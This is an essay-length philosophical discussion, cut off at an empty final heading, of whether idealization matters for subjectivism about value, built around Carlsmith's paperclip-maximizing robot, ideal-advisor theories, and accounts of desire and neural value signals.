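# Does idealization add anything to subjectivism when an agent's values can be read directly?

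## The question and the terms it needs

Subjectivism about value is the view that an agent's own attitudes, such as its desires or values, make things valuable for that agent. It is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what value is and what, if anything, makes claims about it true. Realists, the subjectivists' usual opponents, hold that some things are valuable whatever anybody thinks or wants. Most subjectivists appeal to the attitudes an agent would have under improved conditions, such as with full information or after careful reflection, rather than the attitudes it has now. Philosophers call this step idealization.

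The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that idealization does little to determine what is valuable relative to one kind of agent. Such an agent's values already fit together, and an observer can identify them without asking what the agent would do or want in other conditions. One example is an imaginary robot whose design contains the written goal of making paperclips. An observer can find out what is valuable relative to the robot by looking. Carlsmith thinks humans are different, because no part of a person holds a written statement of that person's values.

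To test the argument, we take different agents, say what is valuable relative to each one, and ask at each step whether the agent's actual attitudes are enough to give the answer. Carlsmith uses "valuable relative to an agent" to mean roughly that something gives that agent reasons to act, and does so in its own right rather than merely as a means to something else. This implies nothing about its value relative to anyone else, so a warehouse full of paperclips can be valuable relative to the robot and a nuisance relative to the warehouse's owner.

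### Desires, and why subjectivists start from them

Desire is the attitude that subjectivists appeal to most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire groups it with wishes, preferences, cravings and goals as "pro attitudes", and reports a dispute over whether these are fundamentally one mental state or many. Carlsmith's list is longer and includes judgments, commitments and plans.

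A desire is intrinsic when someone wants a thing for its own sake, and instrumental when they want it as a means to something else. A man running for a train wants to catch it so he can get to the hospital and be with his sister. If she turned up beside him on the platform, he would stop running but still want her company, and he need not want it for the sake of anything further. If he is running for the wrong train, he is making an instrumental mistake, an error about how to get what he already wants for its own sake. Correcting it sends him to another platform without changing his intrinsic desires.

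The appeal of building value out of states like these is partly that many philosophers find it hard to believe that value is a brute feature of the world, like mass or charge. David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) offers a theory that reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, and so requires nothing that a naturalist doesn't already believe in. Another part of the appeal comes from David Hume's picture of means and ends, on which inquiry can show people how to get what they want but cannot supply their ultimate ends.

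Subjectivists also want a person's good to engage that person in some way. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) takes from Peter Railton the requirement that an account of someone's good must not be "intolerably alienating". He illustrates it with a parent who tells a child to try a food because the child might like it. If this persuades the child, it does so by appealing to the child's own tastes.

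Carlsmith grants that there could be perfectly coherent agents who want above all to eat bricks, or to maximize suffering, and that a subjectivist must say that at least some of them are making no mistake. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, accepts a milder version of this consequence: some people may be so constituted that not very appetizing things are essential to their flourishing, and he would rather call such ends immoral or ugly than insist that they could never be good for anyone. This is a serious objection to subjectivism, but it does little to decide between versions with and without idealization, because a well-informed brick-eater may go on wanting bricks.

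### Room for error

On the simplest form of subjectivism, whatever a person wants is good for them because they want it. Nobody could then be wrong about their own good. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics (2006)*, a blog post, objects to a similar view about morality, on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. It argues that merely holding an attitude would then make that attitude right for you, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection pointless.

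People don't treat their own wants as infallible. Sobel describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. He also describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. A person's actual desires can therefore include things that wouldn't benefit them and miss things that would. Such cases motivate restrictions on which responses count. David Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his later reply to Sobel, that philosophers who build normative facts out of human responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

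How much correction such cases call for depends on whether the desire is instrumental or intrinsic. If the woman wants the marriage for companionship, her mistake is instrumental, and her actual desire for companionship is enough to show that it is a mistake. Actual-desire subjectivism, the view that an agent's actual desires (usually only the intrinsic ones) settle what is valuable for that agent, can therefore explain the case without imagining an improved version of her. If she wants to be married to this man for its own sake, better information about means won't change the desire, and anyone who still thinks she is mistaken needs something more, usually idealization.

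### What "and because" is for

Carlsmith defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that X has intrinsic value relative to an agent A if and only if, and because, A would hold certain evaluative attitudes toward X after some idealization procedure. He leaves both the attitudes and the procedure open. The procedure could involve, for example, full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, or long argument and reflection.

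Without the words "and because", the definition fails to separate subjectivism from realism. Take a realist who believes that friendship is good whatever anyone thinks of it, and that a fully informed person would know and respond to its goodness. This realist can agree that friendship is valuable relative to A if and only if an idealized A would favour it. But the realist holds that idealized A favours friendship because it is good, while the subjectivist holds that it is good, relative to A, because idealized A favours it. Sobel draws the same distinction for theories of well-being when he separates desires that ground a person's good from desires that merely vary along with it or track it.

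Someone who thinks every idealized agent would favour the same things can still be a subjectivist rather than a realist, provided they also think those things are valuable because the agents favour them.

A response constitutes a value when it makes the thing valuable, and reveals a value when it only shows one that something else has fixed. For example, when parents name their baby Marta, their decision makes Marta her name, and a nurse who later reads the wristband only finds out what the name is. If the nurse says "Maria", she is wrong, and better light might have helped her. But if the parents had chosen Maria, that would have been the baby's name. A listener's delight might make a piece of music good for her, or it might reveal a goodness the music already had, and nobody can tell which by watching her face.

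Improving the conditions for a response has an obvious point when the response reveals a fact, so the nurse should read in good light. It is harder to see why the parents should decide in good light when whatever they decide will be the name. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) develops from a difficulty of this kind his demand that subjectivists give a rationale for idealizing.

### Five classic versions

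Carlsmith's formula generalizes over an old family of theories, whose members idealize rather different things.

Henry Sidgwick idealized desires in *Methods of Ethics*. He started from Thomas Hobbes's proposal that a man calls good whatever he desires, but objected that what a man desires is only an apparent good, which may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple" that disappoints him once he has it. On Sidgwick's account, the good is what someone would desire if he thought it attainable and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. For a person's good on the whole, the forecast must cover the consequences of every course open to him.

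Roderick Firth idealized reactions in 1952. On his theory, an ethical claim about an act is a claim about how an ideal observer would react to it. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer is omniscient about nonmoral facts, omnipercipient (able to perceive or picture everything), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and in other respects normal. The omniscience is limited to nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define moral facts by the reactions of an observer who already knew them.

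Railton's account idealizes advice. A+ is a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and whose instrumental reasoning is faultless. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make things worse, and that he would do better to want clear liquids. The definition refers to A's position rather than A+'s own because their needs differ. For instance, A may badly need more information, while A+ has no use for it. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

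According to Lewis, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. These conditions are less demanding than Railton's because, on Sobel's reading, Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

From 1979 on, Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation leads to it from that person's "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction. The main correction is to remove false beliefs, such as that of a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams also let deliberation draw on imagination.

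None of the five accounts fits Carlsmith's formula exactly. Lewis's comes closest, but it refers to a "we" rather than a single agent. Firth's observer is not an improved version of the agent, so the observer's reactions don't show what is valuable relative to this agent. Williams's "only if" states a necessary condition, so the existence of a deliberative route does not guarantee a reason. Sidgwick called his account in terms of hypothetical desire intelligible and admissible, but said it accorded better with common sense to define one's good on the whole as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. This second definition brings in a dictate of reason that the first had kept out.

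Railton is hard to classify because he says explicitly that the wants of the ideal self are not what makes the claim true. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of certain facts about him and his circumstances (his constitution, his tastes, the effects of milk), and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and assigns a chance of one in five to an event of radioactive decay. The physicist gives that estimate because the chance is one in five, not the other way round. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, accordingly describes the account as one on which natural facts, independent of subjective opinion, constitute value. A+ therefore only reveals A's good, so on a strict reading Railton falls outside Carlsmith's definition. Sobel still counts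 him among the subjectivists, with some reason, since the facts that constitute Lonnie's good include what he likes and could come to like. Whether Railton is a subjectivist depends on whether such dispositions count as Lonnie's own attitudes.

### Well-being, reasons and value

These authors also differ in what they are trying to explain. A theory of well-being is about what benefits a person. Railton's subject is close to this. In *Facts and Values*, an essay first published in 1986, Railton (2003) says he means the generic or non-moral goodness at issue when people argue about what someone's good consists in. A theory of reasons for action, such as Williams's, is about what counts in favour of someone's doing something. A theory of value may be wider than either. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael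 Smith discusses judgments that an act is right, while Lewis proposes a definition of value in general.

What a person has reason to do, what is valuable relative to her, and what is good for her can differ. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may want, with full information and a clear head, to go through with it. That desire is a good candidate for a reason to donate, and the stranger's recovery may well be valuable relative to her, but it would be odd to conclude that losing the kidney is good for her. Rosati points out more generally that not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good. Theories of well-being therefore have to pick out the right subset of a person's informed desires, which Sobel admits has proved difficult. Subjectivists about reasons have typically not felt the need to restrict informed desires in this way.

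Because of this difference, an argument about well-being may not apply to reasons. Sobel defends idealization for well-being and believes his argument extends to reasons. Many of his examples concern tastes, where people plausibly don't know what they would like until they have tried it, and he concedes that a subjectivist account is much more contentious outside matters of taste. Carlsmith's question is about value that gives an agent reasons, so it is closer to Williams's concerns than to Railton's. He can therefore ask what is valuable relative to a robot without first deciding whether anything can benefit a robot.

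The first question is whether idealization adds anything to an account of what is valuable relative to an agent when the agent's values are coherent and an observer can read them directly. The second is whether, if human values cannot be read that way, a person's actual intrinsic desires still settle what is valuable relative to that person, or whether this depends on attitudes the person would have only after idealization.

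## An agent whose values can be read directly

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a robot, Clippy, that wants as many paperclips as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence have long used such machines to argue that a very intelligent system could have a pointless goal, but Carlsmith uses Clippy to ask where an agent's standard of value comes from.

He imagines a "utility function slot" in Clippy's design, where the programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Clippy's could be the number of paperclips. Clippy consistently chooses more clips over fewer because of what is in the slot. Its choices therefore reveal its values but don't constitute them, and someone who had never seen it act could learn its values by reading the slot.

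### The argument

Carlsmith makes his case in a few lines. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An observer can identify Clippy's goal without asking how Clippy behaves, or how it would behave under better conditions.
2. The goal is coherent: its rankings of outcomes never contradict one another or go round in a circle.
3. If subjectivism is true, an agent's own values set the standard for what is valuable relative to that agent.
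4. The goal in the slot is therefore the standard for Clippy.
5. An idealized Clippy would have either the same goal or a different one. If it had the same goal, its preferences would only reveal a standard that the slot already fixes. If it had a different goal, its preferences would be the wrong standard for Clippy.
6. So asking what an idealized Clippy would want adds nothing to the standard.

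An idealizing subjectivist will object to the move from step 3 to step 4, because on that view the standard is what Clippy would favour after idealization, not what it favours now. But as long as idealization doesn't change the goal, the two sides agree about what is valuable relative to Clippy and disagree only about what makes it valuable. Suppose engineers build a fully informed copy of Clippy. The copy favours paperclips because the engineers copied the slot. Since the copy's preference comes from the original's goal, it is hard to see how that preference could help to make paperclips valuable relative to the original. If the copy favoured staples instead, a subjectivist would have to explain why its preferences should govern a robot that favours paperclips.

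Carlsmith concludes cautiously that in such a case appeals to idealization "don't seem to do very much useful normative work", which leaves open whether they are useful in other ways.

### Two machines

Suppose Clippy has time to run only one of two machines. It expects 90 clips from machine A and 60 from machine B, but A is broken and will yield none.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Clippy's choice |
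|---|---|---|---|
| What Clippy expects | 90 clips | 60 clips | A |
| What would happen | 0 clips | 60 clips | B |

Better information changes Clippy's choice from A to B, but not its ranking of 60 clips above none, which it had before anyone looked at the machines. That ranking and the fact that A is broken are enough to make running B the better option relative to Clippy.

The same is true if Clippy has doubts about A. If it gives A a probability p of working, and a working A would yield 90 clips, then A's expected yield is 90p. Clippy therefore does better to run A if p is above two-thirds and B if p is below. Clippy can revise p by inspecting the machine, but it can't learn from the inspection how much to care about each extra clip. Another robot might need to fill an order for 80 clips and have no use for a smaller batch. It should choose A at any probability above zero, because B could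 never fill the order. The two robots could have the same information about the machines and still differ about which to run.

Sharon Street, who holds that an agent's reasons follow from that agent's own evaluative judgments, explains mistakes about means without appealing to an improved version of the agent. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, adapts one of her examples. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realize she can only get there by plane. On Street's account, she already has a reason to take the plane, because judging that she has reason to pursue an end includes judging that she has reason to take the necessary means, "whatever those may be". By the same reasoning, Clippy has a reason to run B even while it is switching on A, because running B is the only way it can get any clips.

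Imagining a better-informed Clippy can still help in working out what to do, much as it can help to ask what a good mechanic would do. But the mechanic's choice of B doesn't make B the better machine.

### Upgrades and replacements

We can also use the slot to check whether an idealization has preserved an agent's values or replaced them. Suppose the engineers try two upgrades on two copies of Clippy. The first copy learns a great deal of metallurgy and can now repair machine A, and its slot still contains "maximize paperclips". The second learns just as much, but its slot now contains "maximize staples". Both robots are glad of their upgrades, the second because it now expects there to be more staples. An interviewer who didn't know what Clippy had wanted beforehand couldn't tell from their answers which upgrade had gone wrong.

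An engineer can compare the slot's contents before and after and see at once whether they have changed. Carlsmith makes this point when he says that we can increase Clippy's knowledge and intelligence while holding the contents of the slot fixed, and so ensure that the more sophisticated robot is still a paperclip maximizer.

The comparison can't reveal what Clippy's values were. To check that an upgrade preserved them, the engineer must already know them, so she has the standard before the upgrade begins. If Clippy had no slot and no other record of its goal, she would have nothing to compare the result with.

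### Four kinds of agent

The argument assumes that Clippy's values are both readable and coherent. Varying these two conditions separately shows that idealization can have more than one role. The philosopher Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be.

| The agent's values | Example | Role of idealization |
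|---|---|---|
| Readable and coherent | Clippy | Idle |
| Readable but conflicting | A robot that ranks three products in a circle | Constitutes the standard where the values conflict, if anything does |
| Coherent but hidden | A sealed robot with a goal inside | Evidence of the standard |
| Neither readable nor coherent | A human being, as Carlsmith sees us | Constitutes the standard, if anything does |

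An agent's values can be readable and still conflict. A robot's slot might rank clips above staples, staples above tacks, and tacks above clips. If the robot has clips, it will pay a little to swap them for tacks, a little more to swap the tacks for staples, and more again to get back to clips. It then has what it started with and less money. Carlsmith's human example is Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco for a vacation, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. On reflection, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last.

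That seems sensible, but she has other options. She could start a ranking with any of the three cities and follow the cycle from there. Each of these rankings keeps two of her three preferences, and nothing in the preferences themselves favours one ranking over the others. She might also have a settled rule about which preference gives way. If so, her values were coherent all along, and an observer only had to read the rule as well. If she has no such rule but one ranking is still right for her, the reflection she would go through is a natural candidate for what makes it right.

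Levy raises the same difficulty for Street. Suppose you judge that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and at the same time that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup, fully aware that you can't have both. On Street's view, this conflict prevents either from being a genuine judgment, so neither gives you a reason. Levy finds this implausible, because both dishes are nice, filling and cheap, and you surely have some reason to eat each of them. Street can settle some conflicts by letting the more deeply held judgment win. For example, someone with a nut allergy who wants a bowl of chili with nuts in it, but also wants a long and healthy life, should not eat the chili. This doesn't settle the conflict between soup and salad, because your views about them are equally shallow.

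Even an agent in this condition has some values that need no idealizing. Suppose a robot wants both clips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. Relative to this robot, ten of each is better than five of each. But the slot doesn't determine whether ten clips with five staples is better than five clips with ten staples. Idealization could constitute the standard for that second comparison without adding anything to the first.

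**Coherent but hidden.** Now suppose that Clippy's casing is welded shut. An observer sees it run machine A, which produces nothing. Perhaps it wants clips and doesn't know that A is broken, or perhaps it just likes the noise A makes. The observer can find out by telling it the truth about A and watching whether it moves to machine B. How an agent would act with better information is often better evidence of its goal than how it acts now, because its false beliefs would no longer affect its choices. But the goal was already inside the casing, and the experiment only helps the observer find it.

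This verdict assumes that Clippy has a goal inside it that is separate from its tendencies to act. Carlsmith introduces the slot as "a certain way of imagining Clippy", and on another way, having a goal is just being disposed to choose certain things under certain conditions. A supporter of idealization might point out that what Clippy would do when fully informed then helps, in a sense, to constitute its goal. But Clippy would already have its disposition to choose clips, just as a wine glass is fragile while it stands safely on the shelf, even though we explain fragility by what would happen if someone dropped it. The disposition could therefore set the standard without anyone having to improve Clippy first.

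**Neither readable nor coherent.** Carlsmith puts human beings in this category. He thinks our beliefs, values and habits of thought form a jumble, and that the idealizing subjectivist wants a procedure that turns this jumble into something that can play the role of Clippy's utility function. Since there would be no stored values to read and no consistent goal to uncover, the procedure's output would constitute what is valuable relative to the person. Whether people are like this is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one value to another.

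### Why the slot should count

The text in the slot has authority over Clippy because it steers what Clippy does, not just because it is somewhere on the machine. If a vandal scratches "maximize staples" into the casing, those words don't steer Clippy, so staples don't become valuable relative to Clippy.

Suppose the wire between the slot and the rest of the robot comes loose. The slot still contains "maximize paperclips", but Clippy now makes plans for staples, saves up to buy staple wire and fights off anyone who interferes. It is sensible to conclude that Clippy now wants staples and that the text in the slot no longer describes its goal. A written goal must therefore have some control over action to count as the agent's own. That control needn't be complete, since a Clippy with a faulty gripper that drops half its clips still wants clips. There is probably no exact point at which a goal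 has too little control to be Clippy's.

This may seem to undermine step 1, because the claim that the slot controls Clippy is a claim about how Clippy would behave. The best reply is that an engineer can confirm the control by tracing the wiring. A thermostat's dial controls the boiler even on a day when nobody touches it, and a plumber can confirm this by looking at the connections. The connection affects what would happen in other conditions, but the engineer doesn't have to work out what Clippy would want in improved conditions.

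One could also ask why even a goal in full control should give Clippy reasons, since Clippy never chose it and the programmers could have typed something else. Carlsmith grants that for subjectivists the contents of the slot govern what is valuable relative to Clippy "just in virtue of being there", and that this arbitrariness is part of what bothers realists. But idealizing subjectivists can't use the arbitrariness against Carlsmith, because a better-informed Clippy would have got its preferences from the same programmers. If that origin disqualifies the actual goal, it disqualifies the idealized preferences too. The worry is therefore a reason to doubt step 3 and subjectivism in general.

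Control isn't sufficient either. A thermostat has a target that controls its behaviour, but few people would conclude that a room at 20 degrees is valuable relative to the thermostat. In another essay, *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith deals with this by stipulating that Clippy's psychology is rich enough for us to say that it "cares" about making paperclips and sees them as calling out to be made. If Clippy were only a complicated thermostat, it would have no attitudes for a subjectivist to start from, so the question of whether to idealize them wouldn't arise.

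### What "maximize paperclips" means

Short instructions rarely cover every case. Suppose Clippy can make either 100 clips that will rust away after a year or 40 that will last ten years. It should make the 100 if its goal is to make as many clips as possible, but the 40 if its goal is to have as many clips in existence for as long as possible, since they give 400 clip-years rather than 100. Both goals are fair readings of "maximize paperclips". The programmers may never have thought about rust, and learning more about metallurgy won't help Clippy choose, because it already knows how long each batch will last.

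One could reply that a working robot's slot would hold code rather than an English phrase. The code would take in a description of an outcome and return a number, and reading the goal would mean running the code. If the code counts clips made, it returns 100, and if it adds up years of existence, it returns 40. This settles the rust case, but it can fail in stranger ones. Suppose the code relies on a camera and counts a photograph of a paperclip as a paperclip. Either photographs of clips are valuable relative to Clippy, or Clippy values real clips and has a detector that makes mistakes. The code returns the same number on both accounts, so running it again won't show which is correct.

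We could ask the programmers what they meant. Their answer would be good evidence if they set out to give Clippy a particular goal and succeeded, but it is odd for a subjectivist to let their intentions settle what is valuable relative to Clippy, which has attitudes of its own. We could also ask what Clippy would say if it thought the case over. If nothing in its present state favours either reading, its hypothetical answer would partly constitute the standard, and idealization would add something even for an agent with a slot.

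Carlsmith's best reply is to concede this and point out how little it covers. The two readings differ over rust, but on both, 60 clips are better than none when the clips are equally durable, so the example of the two machines still works. Neither reading makes staples valuable in themselves. A subjectivist could also refuse to idealize even here, and say that where Clippy's goal favours neither batch, neither is better relative to Clippy. Step 2 then holds only for the choices that the goal covers, and Clippy may face others.

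### When the agent wants a different goal

Suppose Clippy would make 500 paperclips on its own. An office supplier offers to produce 10,000 if Clippy lets the supplier's engineers write "maximize staples" in its goal slot. Clippy should accept, because the deal leads to far more paperclips. Its current goal explains why it wants the change, which it values only as a means. After the change, staples are valuable relative to the resulting robot, and none of this requires idealization.

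It is different if Clippy wants the change for its own sake. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Many people would say that the real or ideal Harriet is the one without the sadism. Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority, since both it and the sadism are desires. Clippy faces a similar problem if we add a second line to its slot, "stop having paperclips as a goal". If the slot also contains a weight, so that getting rid of the goal is worth 200 clips, then Clippy should get rid of it whenever doing so would lose fewer than 200 clips. An observer can read all of this. Without a weight, Clippy's values are readable but conflict, and siding with the wish to change would add a priority that isn't in the slot.

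The hardest case for the argument is an agent that doesn't want its goal changed but would change it on reflection. Suppose Clippy has a part that rewrites the slot based on what it learns, and that after studying all of chemistry it would write "maximize staples". An idealizing subjectivist can say that staples are already valuable relative to Clippy, while someone who reads only the slot will say that paperclips are. Here the two views disagree about what is valuable, not just about why it is valuable.

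Carlsmith can reply that this Clippy isn't the one he described. He calls its utility function "fixed", and in *Subjectivism and moral authority* he stipulates that it would remain a paperclip maximizer even after exhaustive reflection and with ideal understanding of all the non-normative facts. The reply is fair, but it shows that a goal can be readable and coherent and still be subject to revision. If the part that rewrites the goal is an accident, like a leak that corrupts the memory, we should ignore it and read Clippy's values from the slot. If it is how Clippy forms its goals, then the slot contains only some of its values, and an observer also has to read the rule for revising them. When that rule makes the outcome depend on what Clippy learns and thinks, working out what it would conclude looks a good deal like idealization.

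### Coherent agents with repugnant goals

The argument about Clippy applies equally to coherent suffering-maximizers, which Carlsmith grants are possible. Street calls such agents ideally coherent eccentrics. The best known is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. Levy traces this example to a 1999 paper by Allan Gibbard. As a Humean constructivist, Street thinks an agent's reasons depend on evaluative starting points that could have been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Humean constructivists hold that such a Caligula is conceivable and would have reasons to torture people for fun.

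Idealizing him by giving him full information would not reform him. It would help him find and torture his victims. Vividly grasping what they feel wouldn't deter him either, because he enjoys their suffering. We could make him kinder by building compassion into the procedure, but that would be like the upgrade that left "maximize staples" in the slot. A subjectivist would have to explain why the kinder man's values set the standard for the original man.

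Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, would deny that Caligula could get through proper reflection unchanged. On her view, reflection leads everyone to the same moral principles, because reasoning itself commits us to the value of humanity. If she is right, a coherent Caligula is impossible, and the real one has a conflict in his values that he hasn't noticed. Her argument would then answer the objection, but by appealing to a commitment Caligula already has, which reflection would only reveal. Humean constructivists reject the argument because they think the constitutive norms of practical reason may favour morality without requiring it.

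Street also defends a character invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way except that he is indifferent to whatever happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid mild pain on a Wednesday. Street suggests that he may not seem irrational once we picture him in detail. Perhaps on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a monk might on hot coals, and so doesn't really suffer.

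In a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell replies that Street's eccentric is the wrong example of future Tuesday indifference. If the man were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may therefore depend on this detachment rather than on the day itself. To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that produces exactly the same experience whatever the day, and offers the man a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, and if he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as ever.

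The machine example shows how a hypothetical choice can serve as evidence. The two men might behave identically in an ordinary week, and the choice reveals which man we are dealing with. But it doesn't correct the man who picks Tuesday. He knows exactly how much it will hurt and isn't contradicting himself, so Chappell needs a standard beyond better information and greater consistency to call him irrational.

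Some subjectivists try to fault wrongdoers by the wrongdoers' own idealized values. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith recalls one who thought that the Nazis were really after physical and emotional security but pursued it in a very confused way, so better-informed versions of them would not have endorsed what they did. Carlsmith says that even if this is true, it seems very contingent, and he doubts that our condemnation of the Nazis depends on it.

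Other philosophers who start from Hume look for Caligula's fault in his relations with other people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such attempts. James Lenman rules out torture for fun through deliberation within a community. He sees political collapse in a case like Caligula's, where others see a defect in reflection. Dorsey argues that the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines an understanding he shares with the rest of us, that we are socially productive beings. Either account might give us grounds to condemn Caligula and stop him, and neither depends on the claim that he would give up cruelty if he knew more.

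## Whether human values can be read in the same way

Carlsmith assumes without argument that human beings lack a utility function slot, and grants in brackets that this may be an important point of dispute. If he is wrong, and a person's brain holds her goals in a form that an observer could read, then idealization adds nothing in her case, just as it adds nothing in Clippy's.

Some brain state might do for a person what the slot does for Clippy, though nobody expects it to be a sentence written in the head. Whether any state does this depends on what brains are like and on what a desire is, because an observer has to know what would count as finding a desire.

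### Three accounts of what a desire is

Desires move people to act, make them glad when they get what they want, and open them to learning from reward. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) treats these as three rival answers to what a desire essentially is, and in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) he chose the answer based on learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Suppose Nora turns down an unfamiliar street and finds a tea shop. If the sight of tea makes her brain's reward system release dopamine, and so strengthens whatever habits led her down that street, then on this theory she desires tea.

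An observer could then read Nora's intrinsic desires by tracing which representations feed the reward system, much as an engineer traces the wire from Clippy's slot. Nora would have many intrinsic desires where Clippy has one, each with a strength set by how much learning it drives. These strengths could also be fairly steady. A father acts more readily for his daughter's welfare when he is alert and cheerful than when he is sleepy and low, though he doesn't want her welfare any less when he is tired. Theories that measure a desire by readiness to act have trouble explaining this, but a theory that measures it by the learning it drives does not.

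Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days, provided it could represent them and learn in the right way. We also can't tell from the wiring alone which theory to apply to it. Carolyn Morillo looked at the same dopamine system and concluded that its activity is pleasure, and that episodes of pleasure are desires. Schroeder replies that the system only causes pleasure, and some evidence supports him, since rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. Even if he is right, the reward system would hold Nora's desires but not necessarily her commitments or considered judgments, which Carlsmith also counts among the attitudes that might matter.

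Most philosophers who write about desire prefer a simpler view, on which a desire is a disposition to act. In Michael Smith's version, Janet desires a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one. She can have the desire while she is asleep, or when she has no mangoes and doesn't feel like going out to buy one. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose belief causes her to start serving that way. She has the disposition but doesn't want to double-fault.

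If desires are dispositions, an observer has to ask what Janet would do in conditions she isn't in to read hers. But as with Clippy, those conditions don't have to be improved ones. Standing in front of a full fruit bowl, for example, wouldn't make Janet any wiser than she is at home.

A harder problem is that a person's dispositions to act and to feel don't always match. A lawyer might work for years to become a partner and feel nothing when it happens, or when she imagines it. She wanted the partnership according to an action-based theory of desire, but not according to a pleasure-based one. If wanting is a loose combination of both kinds of disposition, an observer who knew all her dispositions might have nothing left to discover about whether she wanted it.

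On the remaining account, a desire need not be any particular thing inside the person. Donald Davidson holds that desires are states of the whole organism, and that someone has a desire if the best interpretation of her behaviour as a whole includes it. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. The interpretation must make sense of what Karl does and should give him beliefs and desires that someone with his history could reasonably have. Daniel Dennett similarly recommends attributing to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs and situation. He counts the system as really having them if predictions made on that basis reliably succeed.

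An interpreter chooses the most reasonable description of a person as he is, while an idealizer changes the person and then asks him again what he wants. Interpretation can look like idealization because the interpreter also makes some corrections as she reads. For example, she will say that the man with the glass of petrol wants gin, because that makes the best sense of him. But the two methods can disagree about someone who would develop new tastes if he knew more.

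Two interpretations might also be equally good. Lewis didn't expect this, and he thought that if someone proved that his constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions for Karl, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. An interpretationist who is less confident has to accept that where the best interpretations differ, there may be no fact about what Karl wants.

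### The search for a common currency

Neuroscientists have looked for value directly in the brain. They start from the fact that people can choose between very different things. Someone choosing between ten sips of water and one can simply take the larger amount, but no rule that simple covers a choice between a film and a game of tennis. The brain could make such choices by giving each option a number on a single scale, a "common currency", and picking the option with the higher number.

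In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had hungry and thirsty volunteers make risky choices for money, food and water, inside and outside a brain scanner. The hypothalamus mainly tracked how much people valued the food, and the posterior cingulate cortex mainly tracked how much they valued the money. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down at the front of the brain, reflected the value of both on a common scale suitable for choosing between them. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher 2012), a review published the next year, pooled thirteen imaging studies and identified a part of this area as the main site of the common scale.

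Other designs point to the same area. The abstract *where our brain computes value* (2009) describes an experiment in which people in a scanner made real purchases of food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with their valuation of all three. *The valuation system* (2013) is a meta-analysis of 206 such studies. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews evidence that single neurons in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex encode the value that monkeys assign to different goods while choosing. The finding that comes closest to reading a person's weights is described in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which casts doubt on a common currency. In that experiment, activity at the back of this region tracked the rate at which people would trade money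 for a look at an attractive face.

Overlapping responses to food and money on a brain scan are limited evidence of a common value signal, because the same patch of cortex may respond to each in a different way. It may also respond to how much an option grabs attention, which researchers call saliency. Value and saliency are hard to separate using rewards alone, because a bigger reward is both better and more striking. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* therefore also used punishments, since an unpleasant shock is salient but not good. The study still found value signals with this control, but they were spread over several regions.

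### Choosing without stored values

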